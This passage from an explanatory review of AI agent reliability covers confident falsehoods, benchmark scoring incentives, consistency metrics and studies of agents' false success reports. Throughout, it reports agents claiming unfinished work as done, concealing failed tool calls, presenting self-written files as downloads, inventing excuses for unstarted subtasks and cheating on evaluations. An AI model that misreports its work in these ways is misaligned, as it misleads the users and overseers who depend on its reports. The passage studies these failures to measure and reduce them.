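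Telling a model to be candid may not even lower the threshold. In the weather evaluation, a model without the official alerts gave false reassurance, describing calm conditions or no immediate threat, in 37.7 percent of its responses. When the prompt told it to disclose that it could not see the alerts, it did so in only 12 of 69 responses and gave false reassurance in 31 (44.9 percent).

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

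Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They compare this with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when half are of each kind. A model that cannot do the sorting will also produce errors when it writes. They prove that

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − correction terms

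The corrections are small when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

This explains why a model has false beliefs, if they can be called beliefs, but not why it states them instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute that to later training and the benchmarks that guide it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If "I don't know" is treated as an alarm that warns of a wrong answer, a miss (giving a wrong answer without the alarm) loses no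 points, while a false alarm (saying "I don't know" when the answer would have been right) loses one. The best threshold is therefore one at which the alarm never sounds.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns an expected *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model would score better by not answering unless it was at least 90 percent sure.

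The scoring problem also applies to agents. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, scores a program change by whether it passes tests. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) points out that under such scoring, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement does as well as one that would have asked. HiL-Bench deliberately gives agents tasks with missing or contradictory information, so that it also tests whether they ask.

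Kalai and colleagues have shown that an incentive exists, but not how much of today's overconfidence it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another cause. People who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and better benchmarks would not change that preference. Xu and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). They proved that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that falsehoods are still avoidable, since a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because "I don't know" doesn't match the true answer but isn't a falsehood.

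The pretraining argument explains invented citations better than false success reports. A model may never have learned a stranger's birthday, but when an upload fails, the error message is usually in the agent's own record. Smyth and colleagues make the same distinction when they check an overclaim against that record rather than against knowledge of the world. The way developers reward finished work is a more likely cause of false success reports.

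### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes this case from experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. In one, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

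Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, training rewards both. Greenblatt also reports almost never seeing an agent say that it might have done part of the job badly. Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer, which is a milder form of the shared-cause problem.

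An employee of an AI laboratory, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted its description of the behaviour and raised their estimate of how common it is, but thought that Greenblatt's way of working brought it out more than most uses do. They thought the behaviour came from simple learned habits rather than a strategy to deceive, and so was easier to detect. They also said that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked, and Greenblatt agreed. Another commenter cited a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had never started a subtask and made up technical reasons for the delay when the user asked about it. The employee replied that early versions of that model had concealed mistakes in rare cases.

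If an agent gives a true answer to "did you complete everything?", it can distinguish finished from unfinished work better than its unprompted reports suggest. The problem is then its reporting threshold, as it can be with an alarm, and users could get much better information by asking routinely. Asking again will not help if the agent has misunderstood the task, as with the security tool. The agent's behaviour alone may not reveal which of these has happened. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical settings, found that some reported success after making no progress. It could not establish whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report to end the task.

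Greenblatt's evidence is one person's experience of giving unusually hard tasks to models that newer ones have replaced. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. Smyth and colleagues have since found false reports from newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on file reviews that were entirely feasible.

### The four conditions behind the 70 percent figure

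Even with a rule for what counts as right, the crossover of about 70 percent applies only to situations like those in the pooled experiments. Wickens and Dixon's four conditions for including an experiment can help check whether a given use of agents is similar enough.

*Users have all the raw data.* The airline customer doesn't, because they can't read the booking database that the agent uses. A programmer can usually open every file that a coding agent changed, so they meet the condition in principle, but it is doubtful that they meet it in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with an agent's work as it happens. A baggage screener looks at one image, but a programmer may face hundreds of changed lines and a long log. The decisive evidence may also not exist until somebody produces it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing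 coding agents tested the code and looked at its results, but their checks did not produce the evidence they needed to notice a hidden defect.

*There is a baseline without the aid.* The usual comparison, between people who have an agent and people who don't, measures the value of the agent's labour together with that of its reports. If the success report is the equivalent of the alarm, the matching baseline is a person who receives the same work with no message and has to judge it themselves. An agent could save a lot of time while its reports made people worse at finding its errors, and the usual comparison would show only a benefit. A baseline without the aid also assumes that people can do the task from the raw data, which isn't true when someone uses an agent to write a program they couldn't have written.

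*Reliability can be calculated from the aid's output.* Benchmarks that record the true state of a database can supply counts of all four outcomes, but often supply only two. Advani, for example, sorted the final messages of failed attempts into false successes, honest failures and unclear cases, but did not sort those of successful attempts. This gives counts of hits and misses but not of false alarms. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's second benchmark always recorded "success" when they finished, like an alarm whose green light is always on. Needless requests for help are even harder to count, because once an agent stops to ask, nobody sees whether it would have gone wrong without an answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoided this problem by having each model commit to a prediction before it chose whether to hand over.

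*Users have met the aid's errors or know that it makes them.* Most people who use language models have probably heard that they can be wrong, so they would literally meet this condition. But according to Rein and colleagues, the condition was meant to prevent a gross mismatch between users' expectations and the aid's actual performance, and a general warning does little to prevent one. Dixon and colleagues' students learned the truth after every trial, but a customer who is falsely told that a refund went through may count that report among the agent's successes for days. As with alarms, an agent's needless questions are easier to notice than its misses, so experience will tend to make its success reports seem more trustworthy than they are.

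## Benchmarks of agents: how reliability varies by task and by run

The cost model assumed that an agent has a single reliability, *p*, for every task. Benchmarks that repeat each task several times, or change its details slightly, can test how well one figure describes an agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest such tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Engineers in those fields check whether a system behaves the same way every time, copes with disturbances, gives warning when it may fail, and limits the harm when it does.

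Their vocabulary differs from that of human factors. They call the share of tasks an agent does correctly its accuracy, which Wickens and Dixon would have called its reliability, and they use "reliability" for the other properties. They measure these with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What the researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether the outcome, the actions and the cost stay the same |
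| Robustness | Reword the request, make tools fail, or change data formats | Accuracy after the change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | How well its confidence matches the outcome |
| Safety | Have a language model search the record for broken rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customers who want an airline to change bookings or pay refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

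The score for outcome consistency is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7 percent of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that succeeds 50.3 percent of the time scores 0.55. The February 2026 draft gave every task with mixed results a zero because of a faulty formula, which the final version corrects.

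### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, but the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

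The contrast depends partly on the scales. Robustness could rise only a little, since even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. About three-quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest reliability scores comes from predictability. This is measured by the Brier score, calculated here as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The score rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting when it will fail. An agent that always reported 90 percent confidence would score 0.33 if it succeeded 17 percent of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80 percent of the time.

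The separate measures are more informative than the composite. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but took them in different orders. Most coped well with failing tools, but rewording the request reduced accuracy by 4 to 24 percent, depending on the agent.

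These results come from two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

### Solving a task every time

A more direct measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all *k* attempts. It differs from pass@k, the share that the agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts.

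Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 percent of their runs on ten tasks. The first always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, so its pass^5 (the chance that all five runs of a task succeed) is 60 percent. The second has a 60 percent chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, although its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds) is 99 percent. Users of the first agent can learn which four tasks to do themselves. The second agent's failures have no such pattern, but its users can get a right answer to almost any task by running it several times, if they can recognise the right answer.

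*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for models from autumn 2026. Experienced engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to real software projects. The requests were short, with a median of 148 words, but the engineers' own solutions changed a median of 471 lines. Each model attempted each task five times in October 2026, and a run earned full credit only if it met all the task's criteria.

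| Model | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Success rates are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found difficult. Opus 5.5's results depended on both the task and luck. Over five runs, it solved nine tasks every time, 38 only sometimes, and 53 never. If it had the same 26.6 percent chance on every task, it would solve about 79 tasks at least once, rather than 47, and almost none all five times.

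GPT-6 Astra succeeded in slightly fewer runs than Opus 5.5 but was more consistent. Of its 117 fully successful runs, 75 were on tasks it solved every time, compared with 45 of Opus 5.5's 133. A success by GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence that it would succeed at the same task again.

Repeating one task does not show how an agent will handle a different one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats consistency across runs separately from consistency across tasks, because an agent can behave the same way each time it retries a task without having a stable approach to different tasks.

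### Errors over many steps

A small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ if every step must succeed and each does so independently with probability *r*. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a 20-step task succeeds 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). For that task to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.7 percent of the time.

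Steps are often not independent, however. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 percent of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes in the others. Each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and so does the whole task. A shared cause concentrates the errors in a few runs, so the formula underestimates how often whole tasks succeed.

Retrying is less useful when an agent's attempts fail for the same reason. If an agent succeeds 36 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 74 percent of the time. If the same misunderstanding makes every attempt fail, three attempts are no better than one.

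The formula can also be too optimistic. Researchers may measure the 95 percent on single steps that start from correct work, whereas an agent late in a task builds on its own earlier steps, which may contain small flaws. If the success rate per step falls to 90 percent for the last ten of the 20 steps, the whole task succeeds only 21 percent of the time. Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound in practice because errors can cascade in this way, but the true figure can be higher if errors share a cause or the agent recovers from them.

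An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors raises its effective success rate per step from 95 to 97.5 percent, and completes 60 percent of 20-step tasks. Agents do recover from some errors. When Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, most agents kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. If that probability applied to each call and every fault were fatal, an agent would complete a task with ten tool calls only 11 percent as often as usual. But a failing tool usually returns an error message, so its failure is easier to notice than a wrong figure that the agent has copied into a file.

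It is also unclear what should count as a step. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Opus 5.5 took 160, although they scored about equally well. The formula would put the success rate per step at 95.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 99.2 percent for Opus 5.5, but the difference mostly reflects how much work each model does in a step. Within each model, runs with more steps did not score noticeably worse, so the number of steps is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed.

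### Task length and domain

The time a task takes a human expert is a better guide to whether an agent will succeed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fitting a curve to each agent's success rate on software tasks of different lengths. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80 percent. Both horizons refer to the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes.

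Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as of October 2026. The most recent models with both horizons date from the spring:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter in each case. METR's curve for Mythos Preview implies it would complete about nine in ten tasks that take a person an hour, but only half of those that take 17 hours. A user who tried it on short tasks would greatly overestimate how well it handles long ones.

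The estimates for long tasks are rough. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview's longer horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's horizon for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, but more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither figure a sound measurement.

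Success also varies widely by domain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 100 percent and 42.4 percent on two security benchmarks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. The same model earned full credit in 23.4 percent of its runs on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. The benchmarks define success differently, so the figures do not rank the domains by difficulty, but they are too far apart for a single number to summarize.

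Models' relative scores depend on the choice of tasks, even within software engineering. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, four models including Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within a point of one another, at about 72 percent. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which gives partial credit, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32.5 percent. The order can also reverse on a single task. On a request about cancelling jobs in a program that manages work queues, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6 percent.

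*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on everyday errands in a simulated world, where they shopped, made bookings and wrote to people, with three runs of each task. With only basic instructions, Opus 5.5 completed 64 percent of the errands, GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent and GLM 5.3 Flash 50 percent. Completion rates also depended on the harness. On the errands that both attempted, an assistant made by the researchers' own company completed 71 percent and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, completed 42 percent. The company has an interest in this result, and OpenClaw lacked some of the tools that the company's assistant had.

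### When the average describes none of the tasks

Suppose that an agent gets 95 percent of ordinary tasks right but only 35 percent of hard ones, and that 30 percent of a user's tasks are hard. Its average reliability is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.77

The agent's average reliability of 77 percent is above the supposed threshold of 70 percent, but its reliability isn't 77 percent on any of the tasks. On almost a third of the work, it is far below the threshold, and that work produces 85 percent of the errors.

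The earlier cost example shows what this does to a user. If, for both kinds of task, a check again takes 15 minutes and catches half of the agent's errors, and an unnoticed error costs 300 minutes, the average costs in minutes are:

| Choice | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it alone | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Accept the agent's work unchecked | 15 | 195 | 69 |
| Check it and redo what fails | 24 | 137 | 58 |
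| Choose the best for each kind | 15 | 75 | 33 |

A user who can't tell ordinary tasks from hard ones does best by checking all of the agent's work, which takes 58 minutes per task. This wastes time on ordinary tasks and gives the agent hard tasks that the user should have done themselves. If the user can tell them apart, they can accept the agent's work on ordinary tasks without checking it and do the hard tasks by hand, which takes 33 minutes per task. This also raises the share of finished work that is correct from 88 to 95 percent. To reach 33 minutes without sorting the tasks, the user would need an agent that was right 89 percent of the time on all of them.

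Users may not learn from experience that the agent is less reliable on hard tasks. The agent fails about one ordinary task in twenty, so someone who starts with ten ordinary tasks may see no failures, and will have no evidence yet about hard ones. Experiments are needed to show how people generalise from one kind of task to another. The agent's average reliability can also change while the agent stays the same. If half of the user's tasks are hard instead of 30 percent, the average falls from 0.77 to 0.65.

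Repeated runs can reveal such a mixture. If attempts at each task are independent, this agent would succeed in all five of five runs on 54 percent of tasks, whereas an agent with a 77 percent chance on every task would do so on only 27 percent. Real agents show similar mixtures, even among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but a user who assumed an even chance on each task in that range would have been wrong about most of them.

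### Can an agent's confidence identify the hard tasks?

If the agent could tell which tasks it was likely to fail, the user would not have to work this out. Rabanser and colleagues test two properties that this requires. Calibration means that the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher for successes than for failures. They measure discrimination by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

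An agent can be well calibrated and still not help the user. In the mixture example, an agent that reported 77 percent confidence on every task would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A second agent that reported 95 percent on ordinary tasks and 35 percent on hard ones would be just as well calibrated, and its AUROC would be about 0.86. Only the second agent would let the user reach the 33 minutes.

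The agents on Princeton's dashboard score between 0.54 and 0.75 at detecting their own failures. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, ties with a much less accurate one for the lowest score. In the standard model with two overlapping bell curves, 0.75 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.95 and 0.54 to about 0.14. Even the highest-scoring agent is therefore slightly worse at detecting its own failures than Schuler's example aid was at detecting faults (*d′* of 1.1).

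Calibration has improved more than discrimination. Older models were often highly overconfident, while the confidence of recent ones, especially Claude models, is closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But discrimination on GAIA did not improve noticeably, and got worse in some of the newest models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results for GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap.

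On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved in recent models, though from a low level, and nearly all models remained severely overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues also found that for most models on τ-bench, a user who accepted only the results in which the agent was most confident would do no better than one who picked results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Rabanser and colleagues collected these confidence ratings by asking a separate question after each task, because users of commercial models have no other way to get an estimate through the standard interfaces. A user who reads only the agent's final message does not see the rating.

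## Benchmarks of agents' reports: false success and needless questions

Users rarely see an agent's confidence rating, so they have to judge its work mainly from its final message. Several benchmarks compare these messages with what the agent did or achieved. Most count false successes, but very few count needless questions.

### Success reports in customer service

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had acted as customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program had compared the final state of the database with the state each task required, and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures. Advani then sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by wording. Phrases such as "successfully cancelled" marked a report of success, and phrases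 such as "I cannot" marked an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 admissions and 361 messages that matched both lists of phrases or neither. Human labels agreed with the sorting for 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 false successes and admissions.

The agents thus gave a false all-clear in 36 percent of their failures, but most runs did not fail. If every successful run ended with a success report, 8,146 of 8,762 success reports were true, or 93 percent. In the comparison with alarms, this is the negative predictive value (NPV). A customer who ignored the reports and assumed that every run had succeeded would have been right 82 percent of the time, so the reports add some information, but the 93 percent mostly reflects how often the agents succeed.

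The figures differ by domain:

| Domain | Runs that succeeded | Failures reported as successes | Success reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | 99.6% |
| All | 82% | 36% | 93% |

About one in nine reports of success on airline tasks was false. If the same rate applied to the message about the $686 refund, a customer who believed it without checking would lose $77 on average, a large loss compared with the effort of looking at a card statement.

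In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Agents may have made fewer false claims there because a customer who can see that the fault remains will object before the agent closes the case. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, since τ²-bench has one such domain, with just 15 false successes.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 reported 13 percent of its failures as successes, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview reported 79 percent, although it reasoned at length before answering. Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

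The predictive values above assume that every successful run ended with a success report, because Advani did not count how many did. If only nine in ten did, the overall figure would fall only from 93 to 92 percent. The assumption also seems roughly right. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models control a robot by writing code and end each attempt by claiming success or failure. Three configurations claimed success after 120 of their 126 successful attempts, and after 15, 34 and 27 percent of their failures. By these counts, 95 percent of the success claims were true for the best configuration and 73 percent for each of the others.

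An admission of failure seems much safer to believe than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that agents seldom say they have fallen short when they haven't.

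Agents also report false success outside messages to customers. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and music apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with such a record, by older models such as GPT-4o, and found that the agents had recorded "success" in 76 percent of them. The share fell from 88 percent on the easiest tasks to 70 percent on the hardest, so a user who checks only the difficult tasks could miss many false reports. On easy tasks, the agents that falsely recorded success had typically made fewer calls to the apps than those that recorded failure.

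### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues got much worse results on a different kind of task. They asked twelve models to review large collections of files, such as the 100 files of a billing service or 240 files of mathematical proofs, and to write a one-page brief. Nothing was broken or missing, and every collection fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model tested. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection. They counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line from it that occurred nowhere else.

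| What the agent did | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

If we again assume that no complete review wrongly admitted a gap, 988 of the 1,140 reviews disclosed no gap, and only 366 of these (37 percent) were complete. Since 32 percent of all reviews were complete, a reader would have learned almost nothing from the absence of a warning. The share of complete reviews among those that disclosed no gap ranged from 20 percent for GPT-5.6-terra to 54 percent for Claude Fable 5, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the five tasks and never opened every file in the other two.

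The gap between 93 and 37 percent has two causes. The reviewing agents were less candid about their failures, and they also failed far more often. Combining the success rate from one benchmark with the candour from the other separates the two:

| Failures that the agent did not disclose | Success rate of 82% | Success rate of 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in τ²-bench | 93% true | 57% true |
| 80%, as in the file reviews | 85% true | 37% true |

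Differences in success rate explain more of the gap than differences in candour. If the less candid agents succeeded as often as the customer-service agents, 85 percent of their success reports would be true. This is the same base-rate effect as in the alarm experiments. At any given level of candour, an agent's success reports are least believable on tasks that it usually fails.

A reviewer may do a perfectly good job without opening every file, for example by searching a program for risky code and reading only what turns up. Smyth and colleagues accept this, which is partly why they counted a file as opened if the agent had read a single line. This defence applies best to the 213 reviews that did not mention the gap. Leaving them out raises the share of true reports to 47 percent (366 of 775). But the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so these agents left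 out information the user had asked for. Selective reading also does not excuse the 409 reviews that claimed a complete reading. The measure could also overstate how much an agent had read, since 18 percent of the "complete" reviews covered less than half of the lines.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, mainly because they had not read all the evidence. Agents reported 83 percent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 2 percent of the rest. Some of the difference in miss rates may come from the tasks, because the comparison pools all five. Reviews that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 77 percent, but their readers had a warning. Task differences certainly affect that figure, because many of these reviews concerned the mathematical proofs, where the defects were hardest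 to find.

A model could also open a file without checking it properly. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the model in some runs restated the faulty step correctly and certified the proof, saying it had checked it line by line.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six of the models to pass parts of the work to subagents, which are copies of a model working under the main agent. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 without subagents to 195 out of 600 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews that did not disclose the gap rose from 81 to 94 percent. The share of apparently complete reviews that really were complete still rose from 48 to 69 percent, because the agents completed many more reviews. Developers can therefore make agents' reports somewhat more trustworthy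 by making the agents do more of the work.

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary file reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they made the collections large and complex partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

### False confirmations and broken tools

An agent can also falsely report success because something it depends on gave it false information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of seven kinds of website and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once normally and once with interference. In 504 of the runs with interference, the site confirmed an action that the server had not carried out. The six main agents failed 70 percent of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a false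 confirmation and declared the task finished at its fifth step. It did not check the order's status, which would have revealed the problem.

On tasks where recovery mainly required checking the result, interference lowered the agents' pass rates by 25 to 39 percentage points, but lowered people's by only 10 points on a smaller set of tasks. So it was possible to see through the forged confirmations. They are still a hard test, because an agent that trusts a website's confirmation will nearly always be right in ordinary use, and most people trust confirmations too.

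Across all kinds of interference, between 54 and 85 percent of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. The declaration only ends the run, and an agent can make it while admitting a problem, so this figure isn't a rate of false success. Four of the six agents declared at least 99 percent of their runs with interference finished, so their declarations carried almost no information. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65 percent finished, but more than half of those had also failed.

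In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put errors in the tool outputs they gave to 14 models: a plausible wrong answer in web search results, a false claim in a subagent's summary, or a wrong number in a calculation.

| Tool | Wrong content passed on to the user | The same, where the model knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% |
| Subagent | 40% | 27% |
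| Code that does arithmetic | 36% | 34% |

The right-hand column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. This is the fairer measure, because a model should usually rely on a search engine over its own memory, especially for facts that change. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II, a monkey, when given altered search results. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated the wrong answer about half the time.

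Some agents noticed the conflict and questioned the tool's answer in their reasoning, which sometimes even contained the right answer. They still gave the user the wrong one and rarely mentioned any doubt. Instructing agents to verify what tools returned reduced the problem without much loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Because some agents had evidence of an error and didn't report it, at least part of the problem is their threshold for warning the user.

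Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied the extreme case, in which the agent cannot do the task. They disabled tools, supplied irrelevant files or asked for documents that did not exist, so any report that the task was done as requested was false. The study therefore measures how often agents disclose a failure, but not how believable their success reports are in normal use.

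When agents built on 11 models from 2024 and 2025 could not open the file they needed, they concealed this in 62.5 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. When the task was to download and analyse a document that did not exist, the agents did not mention the problem in 61 percent of cases. In 45 percent, they wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download. An answer counted as honest if it contained any hint that the content was made up, so the rates would be higher under a stricter rule.

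The form of the request greatly affected how often agents concealed failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, the share of failures concealed fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. Telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still concealed 25–50 percent of failures. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more often when their instructions urged them to report success, for example by warning that an honest report would lower their score.

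### What developers and METR have found

AI companies now look for false reports and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and in the card for Opus 5 the company acknowledges that the model can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. A newer Anthropic card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows a developer's instructions to assert something it knows to be false. This doesn't imply that the model also reports its own work falsely, which is a separate fault.

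OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, so it trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. This training may explain why GPT-5 was the only model in Guo and colleagues' study that always disclosed that a document did not exist. But when the document existed and the download tool was missing, GPT-5 concealed the failure in 72.5 percent of cases. In the file reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models did not disclose that their reviews were incomplete in 94 percent of the cases where they were. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible does not seem to teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished.

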